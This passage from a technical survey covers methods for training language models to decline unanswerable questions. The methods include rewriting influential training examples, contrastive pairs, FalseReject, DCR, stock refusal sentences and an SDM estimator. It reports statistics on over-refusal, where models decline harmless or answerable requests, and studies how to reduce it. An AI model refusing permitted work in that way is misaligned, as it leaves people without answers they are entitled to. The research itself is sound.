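Recall Rewrite made the model's claims more reliable, but the model refused to write half of the biographies and made half as many supported claims. Becker and colleagues found that almost all the refusals were for people the ordinary model made things up about. On a second test with a wider range of subjects, the model also refused some well-known ones. The milder method, which removes claims the base model assigns a low probability, cut false claims and lost almost no true ones. For long answers, leaving out doubtful details may be a better first step than training the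 model to refuse.

### Rewriting a small part of the training data

A few examples can have a large effect on how often a model abstains. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 general instruction examples. They then ranked the examples by influence score, which estimates how the model's tendency to abstain would change if one example counted slightly more in training. They took the 1,600 examples at each end of the ranking, each group 2.5% of the data, and retrained each model after changing one of the groups.

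Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Deleting examples that supposedly encouraged abstention sometimes increased it. The models abstained more when the researchers replaced the responses with statements such as "I cannot independently verify the premises underlying your question", and less when they replaced them with statements of willingness to help.

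One of the original examples suggests why. A user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?", and the response confidently describes what they have in common. Deleting this example removes one instance of guessing from a set of 64,000 examples, but rewriting it also gives the model an example of saying it doesn't know.

These are the results for the largest model, OLMo2-7B, on AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. The last column is the share of questions on which the model correctly chose to answer or decline.

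| Examples rewritten as abstentions | Abstention recall | Abstention precision | Right choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 77.0% | 70.1% |
| 1,600 at random | 50.2% | 72.7% | 69.5% |
| 1,600 most encouraging abstention | 59.7% | 70.7% | 70.2% |
| 1,600 most discouraging abstention | 63.3% | 67.7% | 70.0% |

When the researchers rewrote influential examples, abstention recall rose and precision fell in all four models. For OLMo2-7B, the share of correct decisions about whether to answer or abstain barely changed, so the model gained about as many needless abstentions as useful ones. The rewriting changed the model's willingness to decline far more than its ability to distinguish questions it should decline from those it should answer.

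The experiment still gives developers a precise way to adjust that willingness. The effect grew steadily as Luo and colleagues increased the number of rewritten examples from 800 to 1,600 to 3,200. Examples chosen using the smallest model's scores also worked better than random ones in the other three models, so scoring examples only on the smallest model would save computation. Accuracy on general maths and reasoning tests changed only slightly more than it did after random rewriting.

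### Mixing ratio and wording

The share of "I don't know" examples in the training data directly controls how willing a model is to answer. An and colleagues held the total at 20,000 examples and varied the share that had a real answer rather than "I don't know". As that share rose, the models gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. The effect was strong on TriviaQA and SciQ (a set of science exam questions), where the models know many of the answers, and weaker on harder sets.

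Published ratios of "I don't know" examples to answered ones vary widely. Zhu and colleagues used four to one, which may partly explain why their models declined to answer so often. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which fine-tunes a model before reward-based training, keeps the numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions roughly equal to avoid biasing the model. Luo and colleagues obtained a large shift when abstentions made up only 2.5% of a general training mixture. The best ratio depends on what the model knows, what else is in the data and how much harm a wrong answer does.

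It makes sense to clean the labels before choosing the ratio. The developer can then train versions on data with, say, 10%, 25% and 50% abstentions, test each on a mix of questions that matches what users ask, and compare net scores at the penalty chosen for the product.

The wording of the abstentions also matters. Luo and colleagues used 80 different replies to keep their models from depending on one stock sentence, but all 80 were general enough to fit any question. A model can produce such a reply without checking what information is missing. A specific reply such as "The notice gives no Sunday hours" ties the abstention to its reason, because it is correct for the Sunday question and wrong for the Tuesday one. The case for specific replies is stronger when the data also contains contrastive pairs, in which the Tuesday question appears with its answer. However, it rests on this reasoning,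 since none of these experiments compares specific replies with general ones.

The wording of an abstention also has to match the test. An and colleagues count a response as an abstention if it contains "I don't know", so a model trained to say "The notice gives no Sunday hours" would need a grader that recognises other ways of declining.

### Does the training carry over to new subjects?

Zhang and colleagues called abstention a "meta-skill" that a model can learn on some tasks and apply to others. After training on five datasets, their models were better than ordinarily fine-tuned models at ranking right answers above wrong ones on a sixth dataset. LLaMA-13B's average precision, which measures this ranking, was 80.4, compared with 75.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. For LLaMA-7B the gain was only about one point. When the researchers trained LLaMA-7B on ParaRel alone and tested it on new kinds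 of ParaRel question, ordinary fine-tuning scored higher, 78.1 to 74.6.

More recent results are also mixed. An and colleagues trained models on TriviaQA and tested them on Natural Questions (real search queries), SciQ and SimpleQA. The table gives their reliability figure and includes a baseline without this training, where a prompt tells the model to decline when unsure. The filtered columns use the model's internal activity from just before it answers.

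| Test set | Llama 3 8B: prompt | Standard recipe | Filtered | Qwen3-8B: prompt | Standard recipe | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 74.4 | 77.1 | 63.2 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 59.8 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| SciQ | 10.4 | 63.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| SimpleQA | 23.8 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The standard recipe's large advantage on TriviaQA mostly disappears on the other sets. The exception is Llama 3 on SciQ, where the prompt alone hardly ever led the model to decline the questions it should have declined. On Natural Questions, training made Llama 3 better at declining unknown questions and worse at answering known ones, and the two changes cancelled out. Filtering out borderline questions helped on every set, but often by only a few points.

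Zhu and colleagues also found that a prompt worked better than either kind of training for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions. By their score, the model got 5.0 with the prompt, −0.1 with the standard recipe and 0.4 with CRaFT. On a new set of multiple-choice science questions, both kinds of training beat the prompt, with 12.2 for the standard recipe and 21.4 for CRaFT, compared with 5.6 for the prompt.

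Training can carry over from recalling facts to reading documents. An and colleagues tested Llama or Qwen-style question answering with a passage that contained the answer, and compared the prompt with standard-recipe training on TriviaQA. The training gave more right answers (61.0% versus 58.1%) and fewer wrong ones (11.8% versus 17.9%).

Learned abstention carries over less well between reasons for abstaining. Luo and colleagues chose their influential examples using mainly questions with no known answer and questions with false premises, and abstention rose most on those two kinds. On questions with missing context, rewriting the chosen examples was no more reliable than rewriting random ones. A developer who needs the museum assistant to notice missing weekend hours should therefore include missing-context questions in the training data.

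A willingness to decline seems to transfer more easily than the ability to tell which questions to decline. After the standard recipe, Llama 3 8B declined 92% to 98% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable questions, compared with 50% to 78% with the prompt, even though its training data was ordinary trivia. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models fine-tuned for abstention, including the Trust-Align models, in a setting new to them. It likewise found that they declined more unanswerable questions but attempted fewer answerable ones.

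## Adding contrastive pairs and hard negatives to the training data

Fine-tuning on "I don't know" mostly teaches a model to decline more often. To teach it which questions to decline, developers add training examples that are easy to get wrong. Researchers call several different things "negatives", and each should correct a different error:

- **Disguised unanswerable question.** The question looks answerable, but the information needed to answer it is missing. The model learns to abstain, which should reduce wrong answers.
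- **Answerable look-alike.** The question resembles one the model should decline, but it is harmless and has an answer. The model learns to answer it, which should reduce needless abstentions and needless safety refusals.
- **The model's own wrong answer.** The developer collects a plausible mistake the model has made and trains the model away from it. This should reduce the errors the model is most inclined to make.

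The museum notice, which reads "Monday to Friday, 10:00 to 17:00", can supply training records of all three kinds.

| Kind | Visitor's question | Response to learn | Response to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised unanswerable question | What time do you close on Sunday? | The notice gives no Sunday hours. | none given |
| Answerable look-alike | What time do you close on the last day before the weekend? | 17:00 on Friday. | none given |
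| Own wrong answer | What time do you close on Sunday? | The notice gives no Sunday hours. | We close at 17:00 on Sundays. |

The look-alike contains the word "weekend", so a model that has learned to decline every question about weekends will wrongly decline it. A safety look-alike could be a question from a visitor in the coin gallery who asks how to switch off their ringing phone alarm.

SFT can use the first two records directly, because each has a response to reproduce. The third needs a method that can also make a response less likely, such as preference training, which compares a better and a worse response to the same prompt. Such comparisons can also train the model against needless abstention. If it wrongly tells a visitor that the notice gives no Tuesday hours, the developer can mark that reply as worse and "17:00" as better.

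The Sunday question and a Tuesday question with its answer form a contrastive pair. The reason for their different labels is visible in the notice, which contains an answer to the Tuesday question but not to the Sunday one. The conflicting labels on the two airport questions depended instead on which facts the model happened to have learned.

### SQuAD 2.0

Unanswerable questions that look answerable became a standard test through SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In its first version, every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that seemed most related. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer.

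They paid crowdworkers to write these questions under two rules. The question had to be relevant to the paragraph, since otherwise a system could tell it was unanswerable by counting shared words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible answer of the right type. One paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whale hunting and, separately, the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" has no answer there, but a system could mistake the name of the act for one. The museum's Sunday question also follows both rules, with 17:00 as the plausible answer.

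Rajpurkar and colleagues compared these questions with two kinds that a program can make, to see whether the human effort was worthwhile. They trained and tested three systems on each kind, mixed with answerable questions. The score measures how well an answer's words match those of the correct answer, and gives full marks for abstaining on an unanswerable question.

| Source of the unanswerable questions | Best system's score |
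|---|---|
| Existing question moved to another paragraph of the same article | 83.0 |
| Existing question with a name, number or word swapped | 89.6 |
| Crowdworkers | 67.6 |

The crowdworkers' questions were clearly harder for these systems, which are weak by current standards. But each system was trained and tested on the same kind of question, so the comparison can't show that training on the harder kind makes a system better at abstaining on other kinds.

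About half of the systems' wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answer a crowdworker had identified. Developers can therefore predict many of a system's errors in advance. This supports training against a model's own wrong answers only indirectly, because none of the studies in this section tests that method. The next section covers another contrastive method, contrastive-masking.

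### CoCoNot

CoCoNot, which Brahman and colleagues released in 2024, applies the idea to requests to chat models. It has about 10,000 requests that a model should decline and about 1,000 contrast examples, which are similar requests that it should answer. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of the contrast examples. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on general conversations, then on the same conversations with one or both parts of CoCoNot. The table shows the share of each type of test question that the model declined.

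| Type of question | General data only | With requests to decline | With contrast examples too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 55.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Incomplete | 37.7% | 92.4% | 86.6% |
| Unsupported | 40.6% | 85.9% | 87.7% |
| Indeterminate | 38.7% | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| Treats the model as a person | 69.1% | 86.6% | 84.0% |
| Contrast (should be answered) | 1.3% | 31.8% | 18.2% |

Training on requests the model should decline made it decline nearly a third of the contrast questions. Adding the contrast examples cut these needless refusals by more than two-fifths, to 18.2% of the contrast questions, which is still far above the original 1.3%. The model still declined most of the questions it should decline, although it became worse at spotting incomplete requests. If the contrast examples had only made the model more willing to answer, abstentions should have fallen in every category, so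 the model probably also got better at telling which questions to decline.

CoCoNot has only one contrast example for every ten requests the model should decline, so Jain and colleagues also built a balanced set of 4,000 questions about time. Half concerned events after the model's training data ended or left the time unclear, and the other half, the contrast examples, gave dates for earlier events. When they trained the model only on the questions it should decline, it also began to decline about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none, but this did not happen when they trained it on both halves.

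Training without the contrast half also raised the model's abstention rate on other kinds of CoCoNot question that it should decline, from about 40% to 50%. Including the contrast half prevented this useful side effect. Contrast examples seem to confine abstention to the kind of question in the training data, so a developer who uses them needs examples for every reason to abstain.

### FalseReject

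Researchers have tested answerable look-alikes most thoroughly on safety refusals. A model may refuse to explain how to blow up a balloon because the question resembles one about blowing up a house. Whether a request is harmful does not depend on what the model knows, and neither does whether a question is unanswerable. These results are therefore a better guide to unanswerable questions than to answerable ones the model doesn't know the answer to.

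Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, used language models to produce 16,000 harmless questions that sound harmful:

1. A model extracts people, places, objects and concepts from harmful prompts.
2. A second model uses them to write a question that sounds dangerous but is harmless.
3. A third judges whether the question is really unsafe.
4. Several other models try to answer it, and it stays only if at least one refuses.
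5. A final check confirms that it is harmless. If it fails, the writer gets feedback and tries again.

People then checked the about 1,100 questions reserved for testing. The training responses point out that the question has a safe and an unsafe reading, answer the safe one, and warn about the other.

The researchers fine-tuned models on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 from FalseReject. The table gives the share of responses they counted as successful. SORRY-Bench contains harmful requests, and OR-Bench is another set of harmless questions that sound harmful.

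| Model and training data | Harmful (SORRY-Bench) | Harmless (OR-Bench) | Harmless (FalseReject) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, general only | 94.7% | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, with FalseReject | 95.6% | 64.7% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general only | 91.8% | 53.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with FalseReject | 94.7% | 77.5% | 99.2% |

Both error rates fell, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the model learned to tell harmful questions from harmless ones. The scoring counts a partial answer that leaves out anything dangerous as a success on either kind of question. A model could therefore score 100% on both by giving every question a cautious partial answer, and the training responses demonstrate that style.

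Another FalseReject result suggests that the models did learn the style. After fine-tuning on examples of step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 8B handled only 17% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench safely. With FalseReject examples added, it handled all of them safely. Every added question was harmless, so the model must have learned the caution from the responses and not from a contrast between harmful and harmless questions. A developer may still want this style. "The notice lists only weekday hours, 10:00 to 17:00" is a good answer to a visitor who asks about Sunday, because it abstains but still gives the information available.

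### Discernment via Contrastive Refinement

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (ICLR 2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound harmful before they teach the model to refuse. When a model learns to refuse one prompt, it also becomes more likely to refuse others that affect its parameters in a similar way. They found that this similarity was high between the two kinds of prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed it, so learning to refuse harmful prompts kept making the model more likely to refuse the harmless ones.

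Their method, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), has two stages:

1. **Separate.** The model reads 250 harmless questions that sound harmful and 500 harmful ones, with no responses to learn. Training adjusts the layers up to the middle of the model, so that the two groups produce different internal activity there. The later layers stay fixed.
2. **Teach refusal.** Ordinary SFT follows, on 20,000 general examples and 1,000 other harmful prompts with refusals.

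The separating stage uses an objective called circle loss. For each question i, let s be the cosine similarity between its internal activity and that of another question. The loss is

log(1 + Σ_p exp[γ(0.75 − s_ip)₊²] × Σ_n exp[γ(s_in − 0.25)₊²]),

where p runs over questions in the same group, n runs over questions in the other group, and γ is 16. The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. This is the paper's formula with its margin of 0.25 filled in.

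Two questions from different groups therefore add to the pressure only if their similarity is above 0.25, and the pressure grows quickly with similarity. A pair at 0.4 contributes exp(0.36), or about 1.4, and a pair at 0.9 contributes exp(6.76), or about 860, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model confuses most.

In the table, the first error rate is the average over four sets of harmless questions that sound harmful. This average leaves out XSTest, which supplied the 250 training questions. The second error rate is the share of unsafe responses to harmful prompts.

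| Model and training | Harmless questions refused | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary SFT | 28.0% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, XSTest questions added to SFT | 22.5% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DCR | 12.0% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary SFT | 18.3% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B, XSTest questions added to SFT | 18.3% | 9% |
| Llama 3 8B, DCR | 8.5% | 9% |

DCR more than halved needless refusals, while unsafe responses rose by one or two percentage points. It also did much better than adding the harmless XSTest questions to the SFT data. But those questions made up only about 1% of that data, so a larger share might have narrowed the gap.

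The extra stage takes under a minute of training, but it lowered general performance. In paired comparisons, a judging model rated the DCR versions' general responses better than the ordinary versions' only 46% of the time. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, fell from 45% to 39%.

Lu and colleagues' mathematical argument that separating the internal activity must reduce the spread of refusals contains an error. They show that two quantities are both no larger than a third, then conclude that the first is no larger than the second, which does not follow. Their measurements support the method better, since the similarity was much lower after the contrastive stage than before it.

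### Refuse without Refusal

The responses in the training data can also cause needless refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split typical safety responses into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason that follows it. They then fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful prompts, varying only how the responses to the harmful prompts were written. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

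| Response to harmful prompts in training | Harmless answered: XSTest | Harmless answered: OKTest | Harmful answered: AdvBench | Harmful answered: MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence and reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only, naming the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

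Removing the stock sentence greatly reduced needless refusals but slightly increased harmful answers. Three other models showed a similar pattern. The version that names the request answered 6% to 8% of harmful prompts on Mistral 7B, compared with at most 1% for the stock sentence and reason.

Kim and Kim ran more tests to find out why the sentence matters. Its length does not seem to explain the effect, since a one-sentence reason of about the same length avoided most of the problem. Its meaning explains only part of the effect. When they put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the model answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest questions. When they used 15 different refusal sentences instead of one, it answered 55%, which is better than 39% but still well below 71%. Apparently, the model easily learns to respond to alarming words with any repeated opening.

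They tested this link by adding the stock sentence only to responses to prompts containing one chosen word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", compared with 88% to 90% when another word was chosen. The effect was smaller for "kill" and "money". Each word had only 50 test questions, so a gap of a few points means little.

At least for safety refusals, naming the request worked better than giving a general reason. This supports the earlier argument for specific replies such as "The notice gives no Sunday hours".

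### Changing the evidence and keeping the question

A developer can also build a contrastive pair by keeping the question the same and changing the evidence. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) did this with models that answer questions about images. These models often answer even when the image is blank or shows something else. Each training question appeared four times: with the right image, with a blank one, with a wrong image from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray), and with a wrong image from a different domain. The model had to answer the first and decline the other three.

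In the museum example, the question about Tuesday would appear once with the museum's own notice, once with no notice, once with another museum's notice and once with a bus timetable.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B was retrained on different selections of examples to find out which ones matter, and each version was tested on 500 questions. In the table, "invalid image" means any blank or wrong image.

| Training examples | Invalid images answered | Wrong images from the same domain answered | Right images declined | Right images answered correctly |
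|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 37.2% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Right images only | 96.4% | 93.6% | 0% | 56.2% |
| Right images and different-domain wrong images | 41.1% | 47.8% | 2.8% | 58.2% |
| Right images and same-domain wrong images | 30.9% | 25.4% | 10.8% | 53.8% |
| All four kinds | 6.1% | 17.0% | 22.2% | 51.8% |
| Right, blank and random wrong images | 5.8% | 16.2% | 24.0% | 48.4% |
| Right images with generic unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 72.0% | 0.4% | 56.8% |

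Training on answers alone made the model answer almost everything, so ordinary SFT can weaken abstention even when it improves accuracy.

Generic refusal examples did little to prevent this, although they made up three-quarters of the data in that version. They paired the right image with questions that no image could answer, such as when it was taken. All came from 36 templates, so the model could learn to recognise the questions without checking the image. Two further training runs gave the same result. This is a reason not to rely on a list of stock unanswerable questions, though a more varied list might do better.

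Random wrong images worked about as well as chosen ones, and Ahmed and colleagues conclude that hard negatives do not cause the effect. Similarity may still matter, because the images came from ten domains and some random ones would have matched the question's domain by chance. Among the versions trained on only one kind of wrong image, the one trained on same-domain images did better on both kinds. Varied images may be enough without searching for the hardest cases, but the version trained on random images answered 3.4 percentage points fewer questions correctly.

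The full method adds an earlier stage that trains the model to match questions with the right images. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of invalid images answered fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. However, the method also caused needless abstention, in which models declined to answer even when given the right image. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four runs on the same Qwen model and reached 44% in one run on another model. The final stage probably contributes to this problem because declines make up three-quarters of its data. A developer who uses this design should check needless abstention after every run and may need to add more answerable examples.

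### How many examples, and how hard

A few hundred examples can change a model's behaviour noticeably. Lu and colleagues used 250 harmless questions, and CoCoNot has about 1,000 contrast examples. None of these studies establishes the best proportion of look-alikes. Lu and colleagues kept the number of harmless questions fixed, varied the number of harmful ones from 250 to 1,250, and got the best results with 500. However, this changed the amount of data as well as the ratio, and they ran the comparison on only one small model.

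A reasonable starting point is one answerable look-alike for each disguised unanswerable question. The developer can then measure wrong answers and needless abstentions separately. The next batch should contain more look-alikes if needless abstentions are the bigger problem, or more disguised questions if wrong answers are.

The most useful examples are probably those the current model gets wrong. One way to find them is FalseReject's rule of keeping a question only if some model refuses it, which a developer can apply with the model being trained. This is consistent with An and colleagues' finding that leaving out questions the model half knew gave better results, because the right label for those questions was doubtful. A good hard negative has a certain label even though it misleads the model.

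### Checking labels

Hard examples are also harder for people to label. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to same-domain wrong images, compared with 13 of 140 responses to blank images. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions and found that 7 had answers. At that rate, 1,000 such questions would include about 70 that train a model to abstain needlessly.

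The opposite mistake, labeling an unanswerable question with an answer, also occurs, and training on such labels teaches a model to guess. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators judged 9% of the questions in one yes-or-no dataset and 13% in another to be unanswerable, although all of them had a yes or no label. One asked whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but its passage never mentioned Australia.

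A strict remedy is to keep only the examples on which all annotators agree. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) describes cutting 2,858 apparently unanswerable questions to the 1,032 that all three annotators independently judged unanswerable. Such a filter is expensive and may remove the subtlest cases, but one wrong label in a contrastive pair can teach the model the opposite of what was intended.

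For unknown questions, the developer has to test the model instead.

### Removing shortcut cues

A model can learn the wrong rule from correct labels if an irrelevant feature predicts them. Suppose the museum data is labeled so that the model should abstain on every Sunday question and answer every Tuesday question. The model can then get every example right by declining whenever a question mentions "Sunday", without using the notice. If it learned that rule, it would still decline after the museum posted Sunday hours.

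A developer can train a simple classifier to predict from the question alone, without the notice, whether the model should decline. If the classifier does much better than chance, the questions contain a cue that the language model can also use. The developer can run the same check on the notices alone, in case short notices, for example, always go with abstentions.

The most direct fix is to pair each question with several notices. Some should give Sunday hours and others should leave out Tuesday hours, so that questions about each day can be answered half the time. An opening that appears only in abstentions can become a habit, so some answers could also begin with "The notice gives", as the abstentions do.

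## A worked case: contrastive training and a separate estimator

Adding a model's own wrong answers to its SFT data would normally teach it to repeat them. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (Schmaltz, 2025) tests a way to teach the model to recognise wrong answers without teaching it to write them. The model always answers, rather than saying "I don't know". A separate estimator then uses the model's internal state to accept or reject the answer, and a rejection counts as an abstention.

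The task is word ordering. A prompt gives the beginning of a sentence, such as "Neat plans", and the remaining words in scrambled order, such as "fail luck. without". The right answer is "Neat plans fail without luck." A program counts an answer as right only if it matches the original sentence exactly. This makes it easy to label thousands of answers, but it also counts some acceptable orderings as wrong.

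Schmaltz tests the models on sentences from Wikipedia and on the 720 Harvard sentences, a standard list engineers use to test speech quality. The paper has two versions, from October 2025 and November 2026, and their experiments are different enough to describe separately.

### Contrastive-masking

In this training method, each example response contains a sentence followed by a verdict on whether that sentence is right. The verdict determines which parts of the response the model learns.

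| Sentence in the response | Verdict | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Neat plans fail without luck. | Yes | The sentence and the verdict |
| Neat plans without fail luck. | No | Only the verdict |

A mask in the training loss makes the difference. Leaving aside how it averages over examples, the loss for one response is

−Σ_t m_t ln p(w_t | prompt, w_1, …, w_{t−1}),

where w_t is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gives it. The mask m_t is 1 for every token of a right response. In a wrong response it is 0 for the sentence and 1 for the verdict.

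Suppose the model is given the incorrect sentence in the table and assigns "No" a probability of 0.2. The verdict then adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, to the loss. The words of the sentence add nothing to the loss, but they still affect the probability of "No", which depends on all the text before it. Training therefore pushes the model to detect what is wrong with the sentence without pushing it to produce such sentences.

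Preference training would directly make the wrong sentence less likely. Contrastive-masking does not do this, so any effect on how often the model makes the error is indirect.

The idea of treating the verdict as an ordinary token comes from generative verifiers, or GenRM. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained models to check solutions to maths and word-manipulation problems. After each solution came the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the probability of "Yes" served as the score. Conventional verifiers have a separate output that returns a number, so they cannot easily learn to write solutions as well. A generative verifier can learn both tasks from one loss:

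loss on verdicts + λ × loss on correct solutions,

where λ sets the weight of solving relative to checking. Wrong solutions appear only as text to check, so the model never learns to write them. Contrastive-masking achieves the same thing inside a single response.

Zhang and colleagues found that training models to write correct solutions also made them better at checking solutions on every task tested, although too many correct solutions in the training mixture made them worse. The largest gains came from verifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. When such a verifier chose among several candidate solutions, the share of grade-school maths problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. Verifiers that gave a verdict immediately did about as well as conventional ones or slightly better. Schmaltz's models also give their verdict immediately, so the encoding alone is unlikely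 to improve their verdicts much.

### The SDM estimator

Schmaltz uses a separate Similarity-Distance-Magnitude (SDM) estimator to decide when to reject a model's answer. The estimator predicts whether the answer is correct and checks whether it has enough similar examples for that prediction to be reliable. Rejecting an answer whenever the model writes "No" would be simpler, but the model's verdict may be overconfident like any other output.

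The estimator is a small network that takes the language model's internal activity as input, while the language model itself stays fixed. It compresses this activity into 1,000 numbers and computes one score for "right" and one for "wrong". The higher score gives its verdict. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, turns the scores into a probability using three quantities:

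- **Similarity, q.** The estimator sorts its labelled training examples by how close their compressed numbers are to those of the new answer. Starting with the closest, it counts how many in a row it judged correctly and with the same verdict as the new answer. The count stops at the first example that fails either test.
- **Distance, d.** This is the share of labelled calibration examples that lie farther from their nearest training example than the new answer does. The estimator computes the share separately for right and wrong examples and takes the lower one. A d near 1 means that the new answer is very close to a training example, and 0 means that it is farther away than anything in at least one of the two groups.
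- **Magnitude, z.** This is the score for each possible verdict.

The probability of verdict i is

p_i = (2 + q)^(d·z_i) / Σ_c (2 + q)^(d·z_c).

The usual formula, softmax, has the same form but no d, and its base is always e, about 2.72. If the scores are 2 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", softmax gives "right" a probability of 88% whatever the surroundings, but the SDM probability varies with them, as these invented cases show.

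| Similarity q | Distance d | Probability of "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.8 | 99.9% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 75% |
| 98 | 0.1 | 72% |
| 98 | 0 | 50% |

In the second case, the closest training example has a different verdict or is one the estimator got wrong. In the last two, the answer resembles little or nothing in the data, so a long run of matching neighbours is weaker evidence. The first three cases have the same verdict but different confidence.

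The estimator learns by minimising −log_(2+q) p_y, where y is the true label. For each example, this loss pushes up the true label's score with strength d(1 − p_y). An example therefore has almost no influence on training if it is far from all others, or if it has many matching neighbours and the estimator already classifies it correctly. Wrongly classified examples close to other data have the most influence.

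### Setting the high-reliability region

The estimator accepts a verdict only inside a high-reliability region, which the developer sets by choosing a target accuracy α, such as 0.95. Verdicts in this region must meet the target separately for right answers and for wrong answers, which is the class-conditional accuracy described earlier. Otherwise the estimator could reach 95% overall by judging every answer right for a model that is right 95% of the time.

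To find the region, the estimator first combines its three quantities into one number for each calibration example:

q′ = min(q, (2 + q)^p),

where p is the probability of its verdict. In the invented cases above, q′ is 98, 0, 27 and 10. The search then runs as follows:

1. Discard the examples with q′ = 0.
2. Set a cut-off at the lowest remaining q′ and keep the examples at or above it.
3. For each true label, find the probability threshold that all but a share 1 − α of its examples reach.
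4. If both thresholds are at least α, stop. Otherwise raise the cut-off to the next q′ and repeat from step 3.

The estimator later accepts a verdict if its q′ reaches the cut-off and its probability reaches the threshold for that verdict. If no cut-off meets the target, the estimator rejects every verdict. For one of the contrastively trained models in the 2025 experiments, the cut-off was about 188, so an accepted answer needed at least that many matching neighbours in a row. For the same model without fine-tuning, no cut-off met the target.

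A small change in the target can change the search's result abruptly. In another of Schmaltz's experiments, which used the larger model Mixtral to judge whether statements were true, the search found no region at a target of 0.95, but at 0.94 it found one that admitted 46% of the calibration examples.

The same tests give the best evidence for using an SDM estimator instead of a simpler one. Schmaltz compared the SDM estimator with two other ways of deciding when to trust Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. One used the model's own probability of "Yes" or "No", and the other used softmax in a small added network. All three had a target of 0.95. The table shows the share of verdicts each one admitted and how many of those were correct.

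| Test | Model's own probability | Added network with softmax | SDM estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, as in training | 98% admitted, 93% correct | 84%, 99% | 68%, 99% |
| Social media posts | 96%, 78% | 9%, 85% | 1%, 100% |
| Statements completed by a language model | 97%, 84% | 41%, 87% | 12%, 100% |

On unfamiliar material, the SDM estimator was the only one to meet the target, but only by rejecting nearly everything. The 12% in the last row is about 29 statements, all of which the estimator classified as true. On familiar film reviews, it rejected more than the added network did and was no more accurate. Its extra rejections are therefore worthwhile mainly where users may ask questions unlike those in the calibration data.

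The estimator takes some additional computation to run because it compares every new answer with the stored training examples. But a developer can look up those examples to see why it assigned high confidence to a verdict. The developer can also add newly labelled examples without retraining, which changes the confidence but not the verdict.

An SDM estimator works best with access to the model's internal activity, which providers of closed models usually don't share. In *Introspectable, Updatable, and Uncertainty-aware Classification of Language Model Instruction-following*, Schmaltz (2026) runs the closed model's output through an open model and uses the open model's activity instead. Schmaltz considers this more reliable than asking the closed model for its confidence, but less robust than using the closed model's own activity.

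### Adding the model's own errors

In the October 2025 experiments, Schmaltz fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on about 5,000 sentences with contrastive-masking and a target accuracy of 0.95.

In some runs, the training data also included the model's own errors. After one pass through the data, the model generated answers, and the wrong ones became further examples with the verdict "No". These are the hard negatives described in the previous section.

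Some runs also replaced the ordinary training loss with an SDM loss. An SDM estimator supplied q and d for the training examples, which changed the base of the language model's next-token prediction loss. The estimator was retrained as the language model changed. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (2025) had already proposed building this kind of uncertainty estimate into language models.

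The table gives the admitted share, the share of generated answers on which the estimator accepted its own verdict. In brackets is marginal accuracy, the share of accepted verdicts that were correct.

| Training | Wikipedia | Harvard sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 56% (98%) | 47% (99%) |
| Ordinary loss and own errors | 55% (98%) | 36% (98%) |
| SDM loss | 64% (97%) | 74% (98%) |
| SDM loss and own errors | 72% (98%) | 90% (97%) |
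| SDM loss and own errors, second run | 73% (97%) | 90% (99%) |

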